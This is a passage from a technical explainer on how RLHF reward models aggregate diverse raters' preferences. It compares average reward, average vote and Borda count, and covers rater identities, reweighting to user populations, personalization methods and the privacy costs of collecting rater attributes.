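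The average reward is also sensitive to probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the first group's true rate were 92% instead of 98%, the average reward difference would fall from $+0.52$ to $-0.06$, while the vote share would fall only from 48% to 46%. Few raters give enough labels on one kind of question for their labels to distinguish the two rates.

Theoretical arguments support adding up rewards, but they don't solve this problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and doubling a person's weight has the same effect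 as doubling all their rewards.

Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that choices determine a person's rewards only up to an added constant. They argue that a rule for combining people's rewards should therefore rank responses the same way whatever the constants are, and prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums do so. This excludes maximizing the reward of the worst-off person, because adding 10 to all of one person's rewards can change which response that rule picks. A defender of the rule could reply that it only needs a zero point for each person, such as the reward of a standard default answer.

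### Borda count

On a single pair, pooled training learns the average vote. With more than two responses to the same prompt, it ranks them by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means

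$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y),$$

where $z$ is the random alternative. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward for each response that training can set independently. A real network shares its parameters among responses, so the result can be worse than Borda. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

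Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference between Borda count and average reward with an example about summary length, in which three types of user are equally common. Type A strongly favors long summaries, type B strongly favors short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
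| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

Between medium and short summaries, types A and C each choose medium with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and type B with probability $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$, for a mean of 50.3%. The mean is the same for medium against long, and short and long tie. Pooled training therefore ranks medium summaries first, although short and long ones have a higher average reward. The Borda counts in the table assume that all three lengths are equally common as alternatives and that a response ties with itself.

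The margin is tiny because these users often choose against their own preference. If they always chose the length they liked better, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons with each of the other lengths. Medium also may not be the wrong answer, since it is the only length that no type ranks last. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses, and report the usual criticism that these can be bland.

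It is harder to defend the way a Borda ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward whatever the dataset contains. Pooled training ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below the first when the third makes up 4%.

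To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. This suggests that the problem is neither rare nor universal, but the respondents were not comparing responses, so the rewards depend on a model of how people pick one answer from a list.

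A pooled ranking can also drift when a developer collects labels in rounds, because each round samples responses from newer chatbots. The order of two old responses can then change even if the raters and their values stay the same. Near-copies can have the same effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies datasets that contain many paraphrases of one answer, which can change the rewards of the other answers. It proposes giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

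### Why one policy still needs rater identities

Average votes can be learned from anonymous labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its members' vote probabilities, and the share of votes from randomly chosen raters is an unbiased estimate of it. Anonymous labels do not determine the average reward, however, because populations with different average rewards can produce the same labels. If every user in a second population prefers response 1 with probability 0.482, its anonymous labels look exactly like those from the 40% and 60% groups, but its average reward difference is $-0.07$ instead of $+0.52$. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, however many there are.

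Two labels from the same person are enough to tell these populations apart. If each user judges the pair twice, independently, both votes go to response 1 in 39.8% of cases in the divided population and 23.2% in the uniform one. To avoid asking users the same question twice, Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person. The model learns to predict how often both votes go a given way, and they then give it the same comparison as both inputs. The data need only a tag linking each person's two labels.

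Split votes can come from lasting differences between people or from people having no clear preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeat judgments by the same rater and an option to abstain each add information that the other can't supply.

The linked labels allow what Shirali and colleagues call a first-order correction. Let $\Delta_u$ be user $u$'s reward difference and $\bar\Delta$ the average. Then

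$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Ordinary training behaves as if the first term were the whole vote share. The second term corrects for disagreement, using a variance that the developer estimates from the linked labels. In the divided population, the first term alone predicts that response 1 gets 63% of the votes. Adding the correction with the exact variance lowers the prediction to 40%, while the true share is 48%. The approximation is most accurate when disagreement is mild, so a developer can't count on it to find the right winner when people disagree this much.

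With more information, the average reward can be learned exactly. Suppose one user of every type judges each pair. A user's odds of choosing response 1 are $e^{\Delta_u}$, so the odds that all of them choose it, rather than all choosing response 2, are

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The developer can therefore work out the sum of the reward differences, and so their average, from unanimous verdicts, but discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must also discard those pairs.

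They tested this on chatbot responses with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they lost no pairs because they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and real raters won't vote repeatedly like that.

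The more practical method is to learn each type's reward separately, average the predictions, and relabel the dataset with the average. This uses every label. A rater-conditioned reward model can predict all of these rewards with one network, so it is useful even to a developer who plans to give everybody the same chatbot.

Rater identities also let the developer choose what the reward model learns. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features and prove that a developer who can weight each person's labels, pair by pair, can make ordinary training produce any weighted average of people's preferences. If all labels count equally, training can produce at most one result. For the reward model to learn the difference of $+0.52$ in the divided population, the first group's labels would need 57% of the weight on that pair instead of 40%. Other pairs would need other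 weights, and the developer has to estimate everyone's preferences before calculating the weights.

### Reweighting to a target population

Every average is over some population, and raters are seldom a fair sample of the users. With a rater-conditioned model, the developer can correct for this after training, by applying the group weights that Eckman and colleagues use for labels to the predicted rewards instead:

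$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, r_i(x,y)}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the weight of rater $i$'s group. If the user base changes, the developer changes the weights and leaves the reward model as it is, although the chatbot itself would need further training. The price is precision. With the weights from the deposit example, 0.5 for 800 raters in group A and 3 for 200 in group B, the 1,000 raters are worth only about 500 equally weighted ones for estimating an average vote.

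The developer also has to know what share of users resembles each group. In round 1 of the deposit example, group A prefers the cautious response 70% of the time and group B prefers it 30%. Suppose the developer believes that 55% of users resemble group A, when the true figure is 45%.

| Group A's share | Average vote for the cautious response | Average reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the raters) | 62% | +0.51 |
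| 55% (assumed users) | 52% | +0.08 |
| 45% (actual users) | 48% | −0.08 |

An error of ten percentage points in the shares reverses the answer under both averages. The harm is limited in this case, because giving everyone the cautious response goes against the preference of 52% of users instead of 48%. A small error can reverse the answer only when the population is nearly balanced.

In the first group, 98% of preferences are for response 1 over response 2, compared with 15% in the second group. The average reward favors response 1 once the first group makes up 31% of users, but the average vote favors it only once that group reaches 42%. Between those shares, the two averages favor different responses, so better data on who the users are would not settle which response to choose.

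Accurate shares also don't help if a group's users differ from its raters, as the renters in group A differed from the homeowners.

### Who should count

Choosing a target population assumes that raters are meant to represent people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles they might have. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Each role implies a different choice of raters and a different response to changing labels.

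| Role of the raters | Who should rate | What a split vote means | If the labels change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody misread the designers | Correct the change, unless the designers have changed their minds |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | The answer is uncertain | Follow the change if the raters know more than before |
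| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | The community is divided | Follow changes in the community, and correct for changes in the rater pool alone |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | People need a fair way to settle the matter | Follow the current panel |

Extension is common and sometimes appropriate, though it may look undemocratic. Coyne cites the OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to "our preferences" and preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A company has a reasonable claim to decide matters such as its own product's tone, and it remains responsible for the result. A developer that takes this approach doesn't need a population average and could give more weight to the raters who judge as its designers do.

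The average predicted vote across a representative group of raters works well for questions such as whether a joke is offensive. The answer depends on what people in a community think, so the developer wants to estimate the share of votes. The average can be harmful for questions of fact. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is safe, the votes of people who don't know dilute the votes of those who do.

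The argument from authority is strongest for political controversies, where reasonable people keep disagreeing and a company has no special right to decide. Coyne counts jury learning as an example, because its designers ask whose judgment should determine the outcome. But it meets Coyne's own conditions imperfectly, since the panel should be random or representative and the developer should agree to be bound by it. A developer who chooses the jurors, and can try other combinations until it likes the verdict, still controls the decision. Jury learning also predicts how people would have voted instead of asking them to vote.

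The question about the landlord's deposit involves several roles. What the law requires is a fact, and lawyers know it better than a random sample of people does. How warmly the chatbot should put its advice is a matter of style. Whether chatbots used by millions should encourage people to sue is arguably for the public to decide. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for these dimensions and treating each according to its own model, but this doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. A developer can't coherently claim that the raters represent the public and also dismiss those who disagree with the designers.

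### Methods that need no identities

Many datasets have already lost their rater IDs. One option is then to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the difference between two rewards, so a divided population looks like an indifferent one. Their model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts

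$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ changes none of these probabilities, so pairwise labels can't determine the scale.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, the normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In their experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale reflects those models' judgments rather than how strongly people feel.

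A developer could use the variance to avoid divisive responses, but the variance doesn't show who likes a response and who dislikes it. Two opposed groups and a smooth range of opinion can have the same mean and variance. The formula also treats the rewards of the two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the people who dislike one response are the ones who like the other.

Another option is to use a small set of reward functions whose rankings differ about as often as people's do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 62% of raters prefer the cautious response, functions with 62% of the weight should score it higher. Training requires several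 votes on each pair but no record of who cast them. The number of functions needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

They built such sets one function at a time, training each new function on the disagreement that the earlier ones had failed to reproduce. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function that always picks a winner could. This is a weak test, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts vote shares. The set's advantage is that each function represents a consistent point of view. For an unknown user, the developer can train a chatbot on each function and then show several answers, let the user choose, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to its weight.

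However, the functions are not the raters' actual points of view. Suppose half the raters prefer the cautious answer to a legal question and half prefer the cautious answer to a medical one. The same people may want caution both times, or those who want it in law may want directness in medicine. The votes split the same way in either case, so a calibrated set can reproduce them with either pair of functions. Votes on pairs also do not determine how many people would rank each response first among several.

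Calibrated sets and reward distributions can't be reweighted to match users who differ from the raters, because none of their functions or variances is tied to a known group. If support for the cautious response falls from 62% to 46% in the next round, a newly trained set will reproduce the 46% whether group A has shrunk or its members have changed their minds.

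## What it costs to learn about a new user

A developer who can ask a new user a few questions can tailor the reward to that user instead of using one pooled model for everybody. The system can use the answers to fit the user's weights on frozen reward bases, to compute a user vector with a network, or to find raters who answered similarly and copy their vectors. It can also ask for the user's demographic attributes instead. All of these methods require somebody's time or personal information, so it matters how much they improve on the pooled model.

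### What a few answers are worth

Suppose new users come from the same population as the raters in round 1 of the deposit example, with 80% in group A and 20% in group B. Every question is about caution. The system assigns each user to group A or group B and predicts that their later choices will match that group's majority. The table shows how many of these predictions are correct.

| Answers from the user | Placing by the answers alone | Placing by the answers and the group sizes |
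|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 63% | 65% |
| 10 | 66% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 70% |

The pooled model gets 62%, so a system that uses only the user's answers does worse than no personalization until the fifth answer. Taking the group sizes into account prevents this loss, much as shrinkage does in PEBS. But a single answer then changes nothing, because a user who has chosen the direct response once is still more likely to belong to group A. Ten answers give roughly two-thirds of the possible gain.

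Shenfeld and colleagues report gains for PReF, which fits a new user's weights on shared reward bases. With fewer than ten answers per person, its area under the ROC curve, an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 10% to 15% higher than the pooled model's. Its responses also won over 25% more often on data from simulated people and about 10% more often on PRISM, where many of the judgments were also simulated.

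Fitting weights requires solving a small optimization problem for each user. Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this by training an encoder that maps a user's labelled pairs to a vector. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* likewise infers each user's preferences from a reference set of comparisons, then computes rewards on a separate target set.

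CoPL copies similar raters. It looks for raters who liked a response that the new user also liked, and checks how well each one's predicted preferences match the new user's labels. For rater $u$, the match is

$$\gamma_u = \sum_{(a \succ b)} \log \sigma(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b}),$$

where the sum runs over the new user's choices of $a$ over $b$, and $s_{u,a}$ is the score CoPL predicts rater $u$ would give response $a$. The new user's vector is an average of these raters' vectors, with weights proportional to $\exp(\gamma_u/\kappa)$. A small $\kappa$ lets the best matches dominate. Nothing has to be trained when a user arrives.

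Choi and colleagues tested all three approaches on simulated people. They trained on 10,000 users in two groups, one that cared most about helpfulness and one that cared most about honesty, and then on 10,000 users in four groups with different priorities. The table shows the accuracy for 100 users who were not in the training data, with the smaller of two language models. PAL models each user as a mixture of a few prototype preferences.

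| Method | Two groups, 8 labels per new user | Four groups, 16 labels per new user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| PAL (fits a vector) | 59.8% | 57.1% |
| VPL (encodes the labels) | 60.8% | 54.0% |
| CoPL (copies similar raters) | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| One model per group, with the user's group known | 64.7% | 61.3% |

With two groups, even knowing the user's group added only 2 points, so there was little to gain. The pooled model did well on pairs that both groups judged alike (74.5% for users seen in training) but no better than chance on the others (49.9%). With four groups, CoPL gained 6 points. When Choi and colleagues kept CoPL's network but fitted the new user's vector to the 16 labels instead of copying, accuracy fell to 59.2%. A plain average of the related raters gave 59.9%. With the larger language model, PAL and VPL were slightly more accurate than the pooled model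 but less accurate than CoPL.

Copying from similar users works best when simulated users fall into a few distinct groups, because each new user then closely matches thousands of others, whereas a real user with unusual tastes may have no close match. CoPL also needs the new user to judge responses that earlier raters have judged, so the developer has to keep an old set of questions in use.

Asking new users for their attributes requires no labels from them. Xu and colleagues' DEM-MoE gives all raters absent from training the same randomly initialized default vector, so only their attributes distinguish them. On the toxicity data, where DEM-MoE did best, only 40% of raters appeared in both training and test data. This is some evidence that it works for new raters, but the comparison averages over raters seen and not seen in training, and Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no gain from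 attributes when testing on new raters alone.

Xu and colleagues also asked a large Llama model, without training it on the ratings, to answer as a person with given attributes. Its error was lower than if it had always guessed the dataset's average on the offensiveness, safety and toxicity datasets, but higher on politeness and doctors' communication. The attributes may have contributed little to the three better results, because the model also had the text, which the constant guess ignores.

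### When the personal model does worse

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had a chatbot write up to 30 candidate texts in a user's style and used a reward model to pick one. They scored the pick by its word overlap with what the user had actually written. One reward model was trained on all users, and the others were trained on one user each. On product reviews, the single-user models picked worse texts than the model trained on all users.

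Their diagnosis starts from a formula for the expected score of the best of $N$ candidates,

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the candidates' true scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the true score, and $c$ is a constant. Generating more candidates doesn't improve the pick if $\rho$ is zero, and makes it worse if $\rho$ is negative.

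On the reviews, the user-specific models had a slightly higher average correlation than the global model (0.43 against 0.40). But for 25% of users the correlation was below 0.1, because their models gave nearly the same reward to every candidate. The global model had no such users. Zhang and He blame this collapse for the user-specific models' poor result. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.43 average already includes the collapsed users. By the formula, the user-specific models should still have done slightly better than the global model, unless candidates varied most for the users whose models had collapsed.

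The global model failed differently on titles for scholarly papers, where it did no better than a random pick. Its rewards ran opposite to the true scores on 46% of queries, compared with 37% for the user-specific models.

Zhang and He's remedy is to have each user's model predict a variance $s^2$ as well as a mean $m$ for the true score $y$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \log s^2 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

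The gradient with respect to $m$ is $(m-y)/s^2$, so examples that the model can't predict affect it less. With 30 candidates, this version closed between 51% and 84% of the gap to a perfect selector, depending on the task. However, the experiments used only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset. A separate model for a new user with ten answers would have far less data to learn from.

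Methods that share parameters among users can fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same task, choosing among 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. Each method could learn from up to eight of the user's past interactions. The score is again word overlap with the user's own text, from 0 to 1.

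| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Small ranker with no labels from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

VPL matched the ranker that had no labels from the user, and the other three methods scored below it. When the researchers then gave each user another user's fitted parameters, the scores changed by at most 0.0008, so what the methods had learned was almost entirely about users in general. The chatbot had seen a profile of the user before it wrote the 64 candidates, which probably left little for the selection step to personalize. The labels also came from word overlap rather than from anyone's choices. A developer could run the same swap on any rater-conditioned reward model with little effort.

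*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from some of the same researchers, tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular person. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each of 2,830 questions, one that covers the points the person who asked cares about and one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash also scored highest among the general models, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. The models it beat included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced both, so later models may well do better.

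These scores came from the question and the responses, with no information about the user. When Gemini also received the list of points, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the hard part is working out what the person wants. Part of the 76% reflects general quality, since human raters gave the suitable responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. Gemini may also have an advantage in judging its own writing.

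Adding the user's past questions to the input made the general models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn this history into a list of likely points restored their accuracy and often improved it slightly. Among the models the researchers fine-tuned, no personalized method did better on any topic than a plain Bradley-Terry model with no summary of the user. But each user in the benchmark asked one question and labelled no pairs, so VPL and PAL had to use descriptions instead of the comparisons they were designed for.

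### A limit on learning from choices in context

A language model can adapt to examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask whether a reward model can learn a new user's preferences in this way. They assume that the user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. For each comparison, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice. With many comparisons, the average of $z\delta$ approaches

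$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\!\left[\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\theta\right)\delta\right].$$

The model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models. It multiplies this average by a matrix learned in training and uses the result as the user's weights. To be right for every user, that one matrix would have to turn $\mu(\theta)$ back into $\theta$ for all of them, and the tanh makes that impossible in general. According to the theorem, for some distributions of features and users, the predicted probabilities for some new user stay wrong even with unlimited training data and unlimited examples from that user.

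In the deposit example, the only feature is caution, and the two responses differ by 1 on it. A user from group A, with a weight of 0.85, chooses the cautious response 70% of the time, so the average of $z$ is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If the model has learned to multiply this average by $0.85/0.4 \approx 2.1$, it estimates this user's weight correctly. Another user chooses the cautious response 95% of the time, which gives an average of 0.9 and an estimated weight of 1.9, but the true weight is 2.9. The model therefore predicts 87% instead of 95% for this user, and more answers won't correct the error.

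Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only one simple architecture, although they describe adaptation from binary choices as fundamentally impossible. Logistic regression on the same features would recover both users' weights from their choices, given enough comparisons. The model still picks the right response in this example, but the failure can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation with users unlike those in training, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% for the simple model and from 93% to 69% for GPT-2, a full transformer.

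Their solution is to record how long the user takes to choose. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference $d$, plus noise, until it reaches one of two boundaries. People then decide faster when they care more, and

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

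The tanh cancels. The determined user takes 0.153 units of time on average, so the estimated weight is $0.9/(2 \times 0.153) \approx 2.9$, which is correct. With response times, accuracy for unfamiliar simulated users rose to 89% for the simple model and 88% for GPT-2, while accuracy for familiar users fell by a few points.

On real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, results for unfamiliar people improved from 58% to 61% with four examples and from 63% to 71% with sixteen. People can take in a picture of a snack at a glance, but they would spend most of their time reading when comparing two long chatbot responses, so a slow answer might only mean a slow reader. The method also averages choices and response times over several people with the same preferences, then divides one average by the other. A single new user would have to answer each question repeatedly to provide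 these averages.

### Time, identities and attributes

Xu and colleagues paid raters \$15.87 an hour to judge excerpts for the data on doctors' communication. They expected each rater to judge 15 excerpts in 25 minutes, which works out to 100 seconds and 44 cents per excerpt. If comparing two chatbot responses takes as long, a new user would spend about 17 minutes on ten comparisons, without pay and before the chatbot has adapted to them.

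Following raters over time costs more. Detecting a 10-point shift takes 180 answers per round, which at this rate means five hours of work and \$79. A single date term needs only 180 answers per round in total, since they can come from many raters. Measuring rater-specific drift takes 180 answers from every rater, so it costs \$7,900 per round for 100 raters.

Language models could supply some of the labels more cheaply. When Xu and colleagues added ratings from simulated people to DEM-MoE's training data, predictions improved for offensiveness and safety but not for politeness or doctors' communication. They advise against replacing people's ratings with simulated ones, particularly where judgments draw on personal experience, because the simulated answers can turn into stereotypes.

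A reward model needs only a number for each rater, but somebody, usually the vendor, has to keep a record of whose number it is in order to invite that person back. The labels under one number, and the weights a model fits to them, also form a record of that person's opinions. If a rater asks for deletion, the developer can remove that rater's weights at once, but the rater's labels still influence the shared bases until the next training run.

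Attributes make such records easier to trace to a person, because few people have the same detailed profile. They can also be sensitive. For the data on doctors' communication, Xu and colleagues asked raters how often they had seen a health professional in the past year and whether doctors treat people of their ethnic group equally. The toxicity data includes race, political affiliation and whether the rater is LGBTQ. Users may reasonably wonder why a chatbot needs such information to answer a question about a deposit. European data protection law sets stricter conditions for using information about ethnic origin, health, political opinions and sexual orientation.

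A developer might prefer to guess a user's group from the way they write. Suppose the guess is right with probability $g$ for members of both groups in the deposit example. The chatbot's response then agrees with the user's preference at a rate of

$$0.7\,g + 0.3\,(1-g) = 0.3 + 0.4\,g.$$

Giving everyone the cautious response achieves 62% agreement on average, so guessing each user's group does better on average only if the guess is right more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, the average is the same, but guessing lowers agreement from 70% to 62% in group A and raises it from 30% to 62% in group B. Group B may well consider that fairer. Users whose group the system gets wrong will see only a chatbot that has made a false assumption about them, and they can't correct the guess if they don't know about it.

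### Learning from anonymous labels

Some of these requirements disappear if training doesn't need to know who gave each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes P3L, a method that learns shared directions of preference from anonymous comparisons between recordings of simulated robots and vehicles. An encoder turns each recording into a vector, and P3L subtracts the rejected recording's vector from the preferred one's in every comparison. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these differences vary most.

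Each direction and its opposite become candidate rewards, since one person may want more of something that another wants less of. A new user answers some questions, and the candidates that best predict the answers get the most weight. The table gives the accuracy on further choices by simulated users. VPL uses rater identities here.

| Simulated task | Pooled model | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L with rater identities |
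|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching for one of four targets | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Moving a humanoid robot | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Doing one of four kitchen tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Kalra and colleagues also excluded some kinds of user from training. After 30 answers from such a user, anonymous P3L predicted 78% of choices in the driving task and 94% in the reaching task, while VPL scored below 50% in both. P3L accepts any number of answers, but VPL's encoder requires the fixed number it was built for.

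Predicting choices was not always enough to produce the right behaviour. In the kitchen with four tasks, robots did what the user wanted 5% of the time when trained on the anonymous rewards and 66% of the time when trained on rewards that used rater identities.

P3L can do without identities because its directions depend very little on the labels. Write $\delta$ for the preferred vector minus the rejected one. PCA works from the covariance matrix

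$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\delta]\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]^\top.$$

Reversing a choice turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$, which leaves the first term unchanged, so the choices affect only the average in the second term. The directions therefore mostly describe how the items differ, whether or not people disagree about those differences. In a simulation where every user wants a different target, the items differ largely in the ways that users disagree about. Chatbot responses may differ most in length or topic, and the leading directions could leave out a subtle difference in caution that divides users.

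Anonymous training lets the developer buy a single label from each rater and store neither identities nor attributes. A new user still has to answer the questions, and the system still has to keep a record of that user's preferences. The developer also can't follow a rater from one round to the next, so it can't tell whether raters changed their values or the population of raters changed.
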